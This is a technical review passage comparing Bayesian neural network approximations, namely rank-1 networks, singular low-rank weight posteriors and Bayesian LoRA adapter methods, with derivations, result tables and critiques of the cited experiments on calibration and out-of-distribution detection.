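Sampling added much less in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, which Sommer and Rügamer also co-wrote. The researchers trained ensembles of four or eight networks for tabular data, then ran the small-batch sampler starting from each member. This improved the log predictive density by at most 0.42%, on top of the 1.7–3.1% gained from ensembling. A second sampler gave no reliable improvement, even after an extensive search for good settings.

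The amount of data may explain part of the difference. A small dataset such as airfoil leaves many weights uncertain, so networks near one solution make noticeably different predictions. The tabular networks trained on practically unlimited artificial data, which leaves their weights less uncertain. No study here varied the amount of data while comparing ensembles with and without sampling, so this remains a hypothesis.

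Even when sampling improves predictions, it slows them down. Twelve chains with 1,000 samples each need 12,000 passes through the network, compared with 12 for the deep ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one ordinary network, even on parallel processors. They call for methods that compress the samples into a smaller set.

### What the reversal implies for rank-1 networks

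Jordahn and colleagues cite rank-1 networks but don't test them. The main published results for rank-1 networks use four components, a size at which SWAG still had an advantage over ordinary networks. The rank-1 results therefore don't show whether local uncertainty would keep helping with 10 or 20 components.

Rank-1 networks could also be underconfident, because their usual loss averages the components' separate losses and so trains each component to predict well alone. But their components share weights, so they may differ less than separate networks do. Averaging them would then lower confidence less, and local uncertainty could remain useful in larger mixtures.

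Dusenberry and colleagues' test of up to 16 components can't show whether local uncertainty still helps as the ensemble grows, because the number of distinct images per batch fell as components were added. A better test would hold that number fixed and repeat the comparison with BatchEnsemble suggested earlier at 4, 8 and 16 members, tuning the spread separately for each size.

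## Other low-rank distributions over weights

A rank-1 Bayesian network keeps a full weight matrix and uses a low-rank matrix only to vary it. One later method makes the weight matrix itself low-rank. Other methods leave a large pretrained model unchanged and learn small low-rank corrections to its weights.

### Weights as a product of two random matrices

Toure and Stephens, in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, do without a fixed matrix. In their method, a layer with m outputs and n inputs has the weights

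W = A Bᵀ

where A has m rows and r columns, and B has n rows and r columns. Every entry of A and B has its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation, so the layer needs 2r(m + n) parameters. A 1,000-by-1,000 layer with r = 15 needs 60,000, compared with 1,004,000 for a rank-1 network with one component and 2,000,000 for a factorised Gaussian.

The low-rank form saves far fewer parameters in narrow layers. The first layer of the air-quality network has a 15-by-256 weight matrix of rank 14, which needs 7,588 parameters, compared with 7,680 for a factorised Gaussian.

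The low rank also restricts the average weights. Toure and Stephens prove that cutting the best matrix for a single linear layer down to rank r changes the expected loss by at most

L R √(σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …)

The σ values are the matrix's singular values in decreasing order, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. L limits how fast the loss changes with the layer's output, and R limits the length of the input. The bound is small if the discarded singular values are small. But when an ordinary network trained on hospital records was cut to rank 15, each hidden matrix kept only about 74% of the sum of its squared singular values. The discarded part was therefore about half as large as the whole matrix (√0.26 ≈ 0.51), so the theorem gives little assurance in that case.

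They also bound the error on new data, and this bound is tighter at lower ranks. For the air-quality network, the bound exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative once the rank is above about 11, but the networks in the experiment used ranks of 14 and 20.

### Correlations between weights

The entries of A and B are independent, but the weights they produce are not. Two weights in the same row i share the entries A_i1, …, A_ir, and their covariance is

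Cov(W_ij, W_ij′) = Σ_k Var(A_ik) E[B_jk] E[B_j′k]

Two weights in the same column share entries of B, and the formula is the same with A and B swapped. Weights that share neither a row nor a column have zero covariance. Rank-1 factors correlate the same pairs of weights, but less flexibly.

To see the difference, suppose that r = 2, B is fixed, and every entry of A has a variance of 0.01. Each weight in row i is the product of that row of A with one row of B:

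- If the two rows of B are both (1, 0), the weights have a correlation of 1.
- If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the correlation is 0.71.
- If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is zero.

In a rank-1 network where only the output factors r are random, any two nonzero weights in the same row have a correlation of 1 or −1.

A low-rank network can also express uncertainty about a weight whose mean is zero, whereas rank-1 factors can't change a fixed weight of zero. For example, if a row of A is centred on (1, 1) and a row of B is (1, −1), the weight has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.14.

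The method still has only one Gaussian component, so it represents local uncertainty but can't cover modes that correspond to different functions. Missing the equivalent modes created by reversing the signs of the same column in A and B does no harm, because the reversal leaves W unchanged.

### Why the posterior lies on a set of zero volume

Every matrix A Bᵀ has rank r or less. For 2-by-2 matrices and r = 1, this means that

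w₁₁ w₂₂ = w₁₂ w₂₁

In a 2-by-2 matrix of rank at most 1, three entries usually determine the fourth, so these matrices form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. In general, when a matrix has rank at most r, every square block with r + 1 rows and columns has determinant zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and the set of points where a nonzero polynomial equals zero has no volume. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and r = 15, the surface has 29,775 dimensions in a space of 1,000,000.

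A distribution with all its probability on such a surface is called singular and has no density over the full space. Its KL divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior on W is infinite, so Toure and Stephens put the prior on A and B instead. Their prior therefore assumes that the weights have low rank.

Toure and Stephens mistakenly list the distribution of rank-1 networks as covering the whole weight space, and so present the singular posterior as geometrically different. Once training has fixed the weight matrix, a 1,000-by-1,000 layer has only 2,000 random factors, so its possible weights also have zero volume, much as in the earlier argument about BatchEnsemble. These weights form a surface of at most 1,999 dimensions, compared with 29,775 for the low-rank method. The low-rank method therefore allows more kinds of variation, but it excludes every full-rank matrix. Training determines where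 the rank-1 surface lies, and that surface can pass through full-rank matrices.

### A rank-1 baseline with one component

Toure and Stephens compared their method with a rank-1 network and with ensembles of five ordinary networks. The parameter counts show that the rank-1 network had one component. In their test on MNIST digits, they report 2,406,398 parameters for it. This is exactly the ordinary network's 2,395,210 plus the 11,188 needed for one mean and one standard deviation for each entry of the rank-1 factors. Four components would have added 44,752.

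The comparison therefore covers two approximations around a single mode and doesn't test the mixture that Dusenberry and colleagues used in their main image experiments.

The three main experiments were:

- **MIMIC-III:** predicting deaths in intensive care from 44 features, with records of newborns as unfamiliar inputs
- **Beijing air quality:** predicting the next hour's particle pollution from the previous 24 hours, with data from Guangzhou as unfamiliar inputs
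- **SST-2:** classifying film review sentences with a small transformer trained from scratch, with news articles as unfamiliar inputs

The results are averages over four or five runs. Detection is the area under the ROC curve for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and coverage is the share of true values inside the predicted 95% intervals.

| | One network | Rank-1 | Low-rank | Ensemble of 5 |
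|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC-III** | | | | |
| NLL | 0.284 | 0.317 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Detection | 0.500 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Parameters | 22,400 | 23,300 | 13,600 | 112,000 |
| **Beijing** | | | | |
| Average absolute error | 10.79 | 10.80 | 10.63 | 10.45 |
| Coverage | – | 45% | 79% | 31% |
| Detection | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| **SST-2** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 79.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
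| NLL | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| Detection | 0.500 | 0.613 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| Parameters | 9.9 million | 10.0 million | 1.5 million | 49.6 million |

The low-rank network detected unfamiliar inputs better than the rank-1 network in all three experiments, but its NLL was worse in both classification tasks. The ensemble had a better NLL than either Bayesian network and detected unfamiliar inputs best on two of the three datasets.

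On MIMIC-III and SST-2, the detection score uses only the Jensen-Shannon divergence between several predictions, which is always zero for a single network. The ordinary network therefore gets 0.5 whether or not its uncertainty is useful. A score based on the network's own confidence might have done better.

### Hospital records and class weights

The NLL values on MIMIC-III are hard to interpret. About 8.6% of the test patients died, and predicting that risk for every patient would give an NLL of 0.293. The ensemble and both Bayesian networks did worse than that, even though they ranked patients well by risk of death, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.895 and 0.929.

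The likely cause is that training counted each death 11.88 times as heavily as each survival. This made deaths and survivals about equally important to the loss and pushed the predicted risks far above the true ones. Part of the low-rank network's poor NLL may come from following these class weights more closely. Correcting the predicted risks for the class weights before scoring would make the comparison fairer.

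On average, the low-rank network was clearly better at detecting newborns than the rank-1 network, but the rank-1 and ensemble scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between runs. The Bayesian networks also used 512 draws to measure disagreement, while the ensemble had only five members. The task isn't demanding, since age is one of the 44 features and would identify newborns almost perfectly on its own.

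### Interval coverage on air-quality data

The low-rank network's intervals contained 79.0% of the true pollution values, compared with 45% for the rank-1 network and 31% for the ensemble. The target was 95%. A factorised Gaussian reached 78.8%, so the higher coverage doesn't depend on low rank. SWAG covered 97%, but its intervals were very wide, averaging 87 units.

The ensemble's reported coverage of 31% is surprisingly low. According to the experimental details, its intervals include noise estimated from errors on the validation data. Errors in this task have a standard deviation of about 17, so such intervals should extend at least 33 units in each direction. The average absolute error is 10.45, so no more than about a third of the errors can be larger than 33, and coverage should be at least 68%. The intervals therefore seem to have included only the disagreement between members. A standard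 regression ensemble, whose members also predict the noise variance, might do much better.

Comparing the models after discarding their most uncertain predictions is more useful, because it uses the uncertainty estimates only to rank predictions. When the most uncertain 20% were removed, the average error fell to 8.71 for the low-rank network, 9.42 for the rank-1 network and 9.21 for the ensemble. The ensemble was the most accurate on the full test set.

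### How much the draws disagree

On SST-2, the rank-1 network's draws gave almost identical predictions. Toure and Stephens attribute this to the limited flexibility of rank-1 factors. In their MNIST test, however, the rank-1 network's draws disagreed more than any other method's, with a divergence of 0.210 against 0.096 for the low-rank network.

Different KL weights may explain the contrast. The MNIST experiment used the standard weight, while the SST-2 experiment used a much smaller one, which lets training shrink the standard deviations with little penalty. Tuning the weight separately for each method would show whether rank-1 factors themselves limit disagreement.

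Toure and Stephens suggest that restricting the rank keeps the posterior broader, which helps detect unfamiliar inputs but makes predictions on familiar ones less sharp. The results on MIMIC-III and SST-2 fit this explanation, but the class weights and KL weights also affect the same measures.

A low-rank network can train faster or slower than an ensemble. On MIMIC-III it took 532 seconds and the whole ensemble took 221, partly because the low-rank network made 256 passes over the data and each ensemble member made 32. On SST-2 it trained in 8.2 minutes and the ensemble took 64.7. Prediction was still slow. In a profiling test with a similar low-rank network, one pass over the 872 test sentences took 0.23 seconds and 100 draws took 32 seconds.

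### An ensemble of five low-rank networks

A supplementary experiment on SST-2 combined five separately trained low-rank networks, with 20 weight samples from each. The result is a mixture posterior with local uncertainty within each of its five components.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-rank network | 80.5% | 0.523 | 0.166 | 0.638 |
| Five low-rank networks | 81.4% | 0.415 | 0.054 | 0.731 |
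| Five ordinary networks | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.066 | 0.658 |

The five low-rank networks have about 7.4 million parameters in total, fewer than one ordinary network has. They improved considerably on a single low-rank network and detected news articles better than the ordinary ensemble did.

The advantage in NLL is less certain because it comes from one run, and the ordinary ensemble's NLL had a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs, more than the difference of 0.019. The low-rank ensemble also averaged 100 predictions, compared with five for the ordinary one. An ensemble of five low-rank networks with fixed weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the spread in the weights rather than from the smaller matrices.

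### Low-rank corrections to a pretrained model

Training a large language model several times from scratch is rarely practical. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, starts from a pretrained model and leaves its weight matrix W₀ fixed. It learns only a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has one row per output and r columns, and A has r rows and one column per input. With r = 8, a 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 65,536 numbers to train, 0.4% as many as its 16.8 million weights. The learned correction for the whole model is called an adapter. Unlike the weights of Toure and Stephens, W can have full rank because W₀ does.

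The simplest way to obtain several solutions is to train a separate adapter for each. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, did this because even five copies of a large model often don't fit in memory. Their ensembles had better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than a single adapter, with or without additional regularisation. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) interprets such an ensemble as an approximate posterior for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language model, although each adapter is still a point estimate.

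Other methods put a distribution around one adapter:

- Laplace-LoRA, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced, fits a Gaussian to A and B from the curvature of the loss after training.
- *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of A by variational inference and keeps B as a point estimate.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.
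- ScalaBL puts a Gaussian on only r numbers per layer, which A and B turn into changes to the full matrix.

In BLoB, each column of the correction is B times one column of A. If Ω_j is the diagonal matrix of that column's variances, the covariance of the corresponding weights is

B Ω_j Bᵀ

This matrix has rank at most r, so with r = 8, a column of 4,096 weights can vary in only eight directions, which B determines. Different columns vary independently.

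| Method | Solutions | Spread | Random numbers in a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA ensemble | Several | No | – |
| Laplace-LoRA | One | Yes | 65,536 |
| BLoB | One | Yes | 32,768 |
| ScalaBL | One | Yes | 8 |

The rank-1 method would need 8,192 random factors for the same layer.

### Adapters that repel each other

*Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)* (Doan, Shamsi and colleagues, 2024) trains several adapters together using Stein variational gradient descent. Each adapter moves towards higher posterior probability, guided by its own gradient and those of similar adapters, while a second term pushes it away from adapters that are too similar. Stein variational gradient descent can also train complete networks, but it then requires several full sets of weights.

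The repulsion depends on the distance between the corrections B_iA_i and B_jA_j, not between their factors, which can differ even when the corrections are equal. One can compute this distance without forming the full matrices, because the inner product of two corrections is

trace[(B_jᵀB_i)(A_iA_jᵀ)]

and both matrices in parentheses are only r by r. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer with r = 4, this reduces the work from about 4 million multiplications to about 32,000.

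Doan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model with five adapters and compared it with fine-tuning five complete copies. CAMELYON17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. The table gives accuracy:

| | One network | 5 adapters | 5 adapters, repulsion | 5 networks | 5 networks, repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| CAMELYON17 | 90.3% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
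| ImageNet | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 79.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.8% |

On ImageNet, the adapters without repulsion achieved a fifth of the improvement that an ensemble of five complete networks gave over a single network, and the adapters with repulsion achieved two thirds. They matched the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and CAMELYON17 but were less accurate on corrupted images. The ensemble took up 2,222 megabytes of storage, compared with 439 for the version with five adapters and 433 for a single network.

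Doan and colleagues take the similar accuracies as evidence that the adapters reach different modes. Accuracy alone can't establish this, and the complete networks may not have reached separate modes either, because they all started from the same pretrained model. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that Bella may miss some of the posterior's diversity, but argue that this may not matter if many modes are reordered copies of the same function. However, ensembles benefit from modes that represent different functions. The complete networks were also slightly more robust to images altered to cause mistakes, which Doan and colleagues attribute to greater diversity.

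Bella covers several solutions but has no spread around each, so it is closer to a deep ensemble than to a mixture of Gaussians.

### One Gaussian against three adapters

Laplace-LoRA gives the opposite comparison, with a Gaussian around one solution against several point estimates. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on six sets of questions with a fixed choice of answers. The table gives the NLL after 5,000 training steps:

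| | One adapter | Ensemble of 3 | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 2.32 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The Gaussian had a much lower NLL on most tasks, although the ensemble was often slightly more accurate (68.2% against 65.3% on ARC-Challenge). Winogrande has two possible answers, so equal probabilities would give an NLL of 0.69. A single adapter did far worse because it was extremely confident in many wrong answers. Averaging doesn't help when all three adapters give the correct answer a probability near zero.

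Lowering a single adapter's confidence with temperature scaling produced most of the improvement that Laplace-LoRA did. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the stopping point and the temperature. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL on small Winogrande from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.66. The difference was larger on OpenBookQA, where temperature scaling reached 0.67 and Laplace-LoRA reached 0.62. This experiment did not include the ensemble, so it doesn't show whether Laplace-LoRA would still do better than a temperature-scaled ensemble.

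Laplace-LoRA also had a lower NLL than the ensemble on questions from other subjects, such as health (1.50 versus 1.95). But assigning equal probabilities to the four answers would give an NLL of 1.39, so both methods remained overconfident.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, one of the two factors of the Gaussian's covariance would be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with as many entries as the original weight matrix. Yang and colleagues therefore store only a low-rank approximation of it, which added about 1–5% to memory use during fine-tuning.

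### Comparisons from 2026

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods on newer language models, including some that also take images. They used ten draws for the sampling methods and ten adapters for the ensembles. They report that samples from BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method often did better than ensembles while taking less time to train. Four of the five researchers had also worked on ScalaBL, so this isn't an independent test of that method.

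They also found that many standard datasets are poor tests of Bayesian adapters. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the pretrained model already answered most questions correctly. On such data a Bayesian adapter does little more than correct the model's confidence, and temperature scaling did this about as well. Their new task, matching a plotted curve to its equation, leaves more to learn, and fine-tuning raised accuracy on it from 67.3% to 96.6%.

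On the smallest versions of Winogrande, the Bayesian adapters gave better probabilities than a single ordinary adapter, but all the methods converged to similar scores as the training set grew. This supports the earlier suggestion that local uncertainty is most useful when data are scarce, although the experiment didn't compare ensembles with and without spread.

In a test on medical images with added noise, ordinary adapters still made wrong predictions with high confidence, while predictions from BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method became more uncertain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

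The clearest benefit came from using uncertainty to choose training examples. Starting with ten labelled curves, Samplawski and colleagues repeatedly added the ten on which a model's predictions disagreed most and retrained it. ScalaBL performed especially well. Ensembles and the training-free method were also strong, BLoB was about as good as dropout, and Laplace-LoRA did worse.

Ten draws require ten passes through the entire language model. Laplace-LoRA avoids these passes but used much more memory than the other methods during prediction, and the gap widened with larger models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) keeps peak memory within 0.3% of ordinary LoRA's and takes 23% longer to train, while a standard variational method takes about four times as long as ordinary LoRA. One can also merge Bayesian-LoRA's average correction into the model and predict in a single pass, but this loses the uncertainty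 about the weights.

One Gaussian does better than several adapters, whereas Fort and colleagues found the opposite for networks trained from scratch. Adapters share almost all their weights and start from the same model, which limits their diversity, as in the experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Small datasets also leave the corrections uncertain and make ordinary adapters overconfident, which favours methods that use a distribution over the corrections.

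None of the adapter methods above combines several separately trained solutions with a distribution around each. Such a mixture would need little extra storage. Laplace-LoRA's adapter for Llama 2 has about 6 million parameters, so ten adapters with a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter would add at most 120 million, less than 2% of the model's size. Comparing the mixture with an ensemble of ten ordinary adapters, after temperature scaling both, would test whether the distributions do more than correct the model's confidence.
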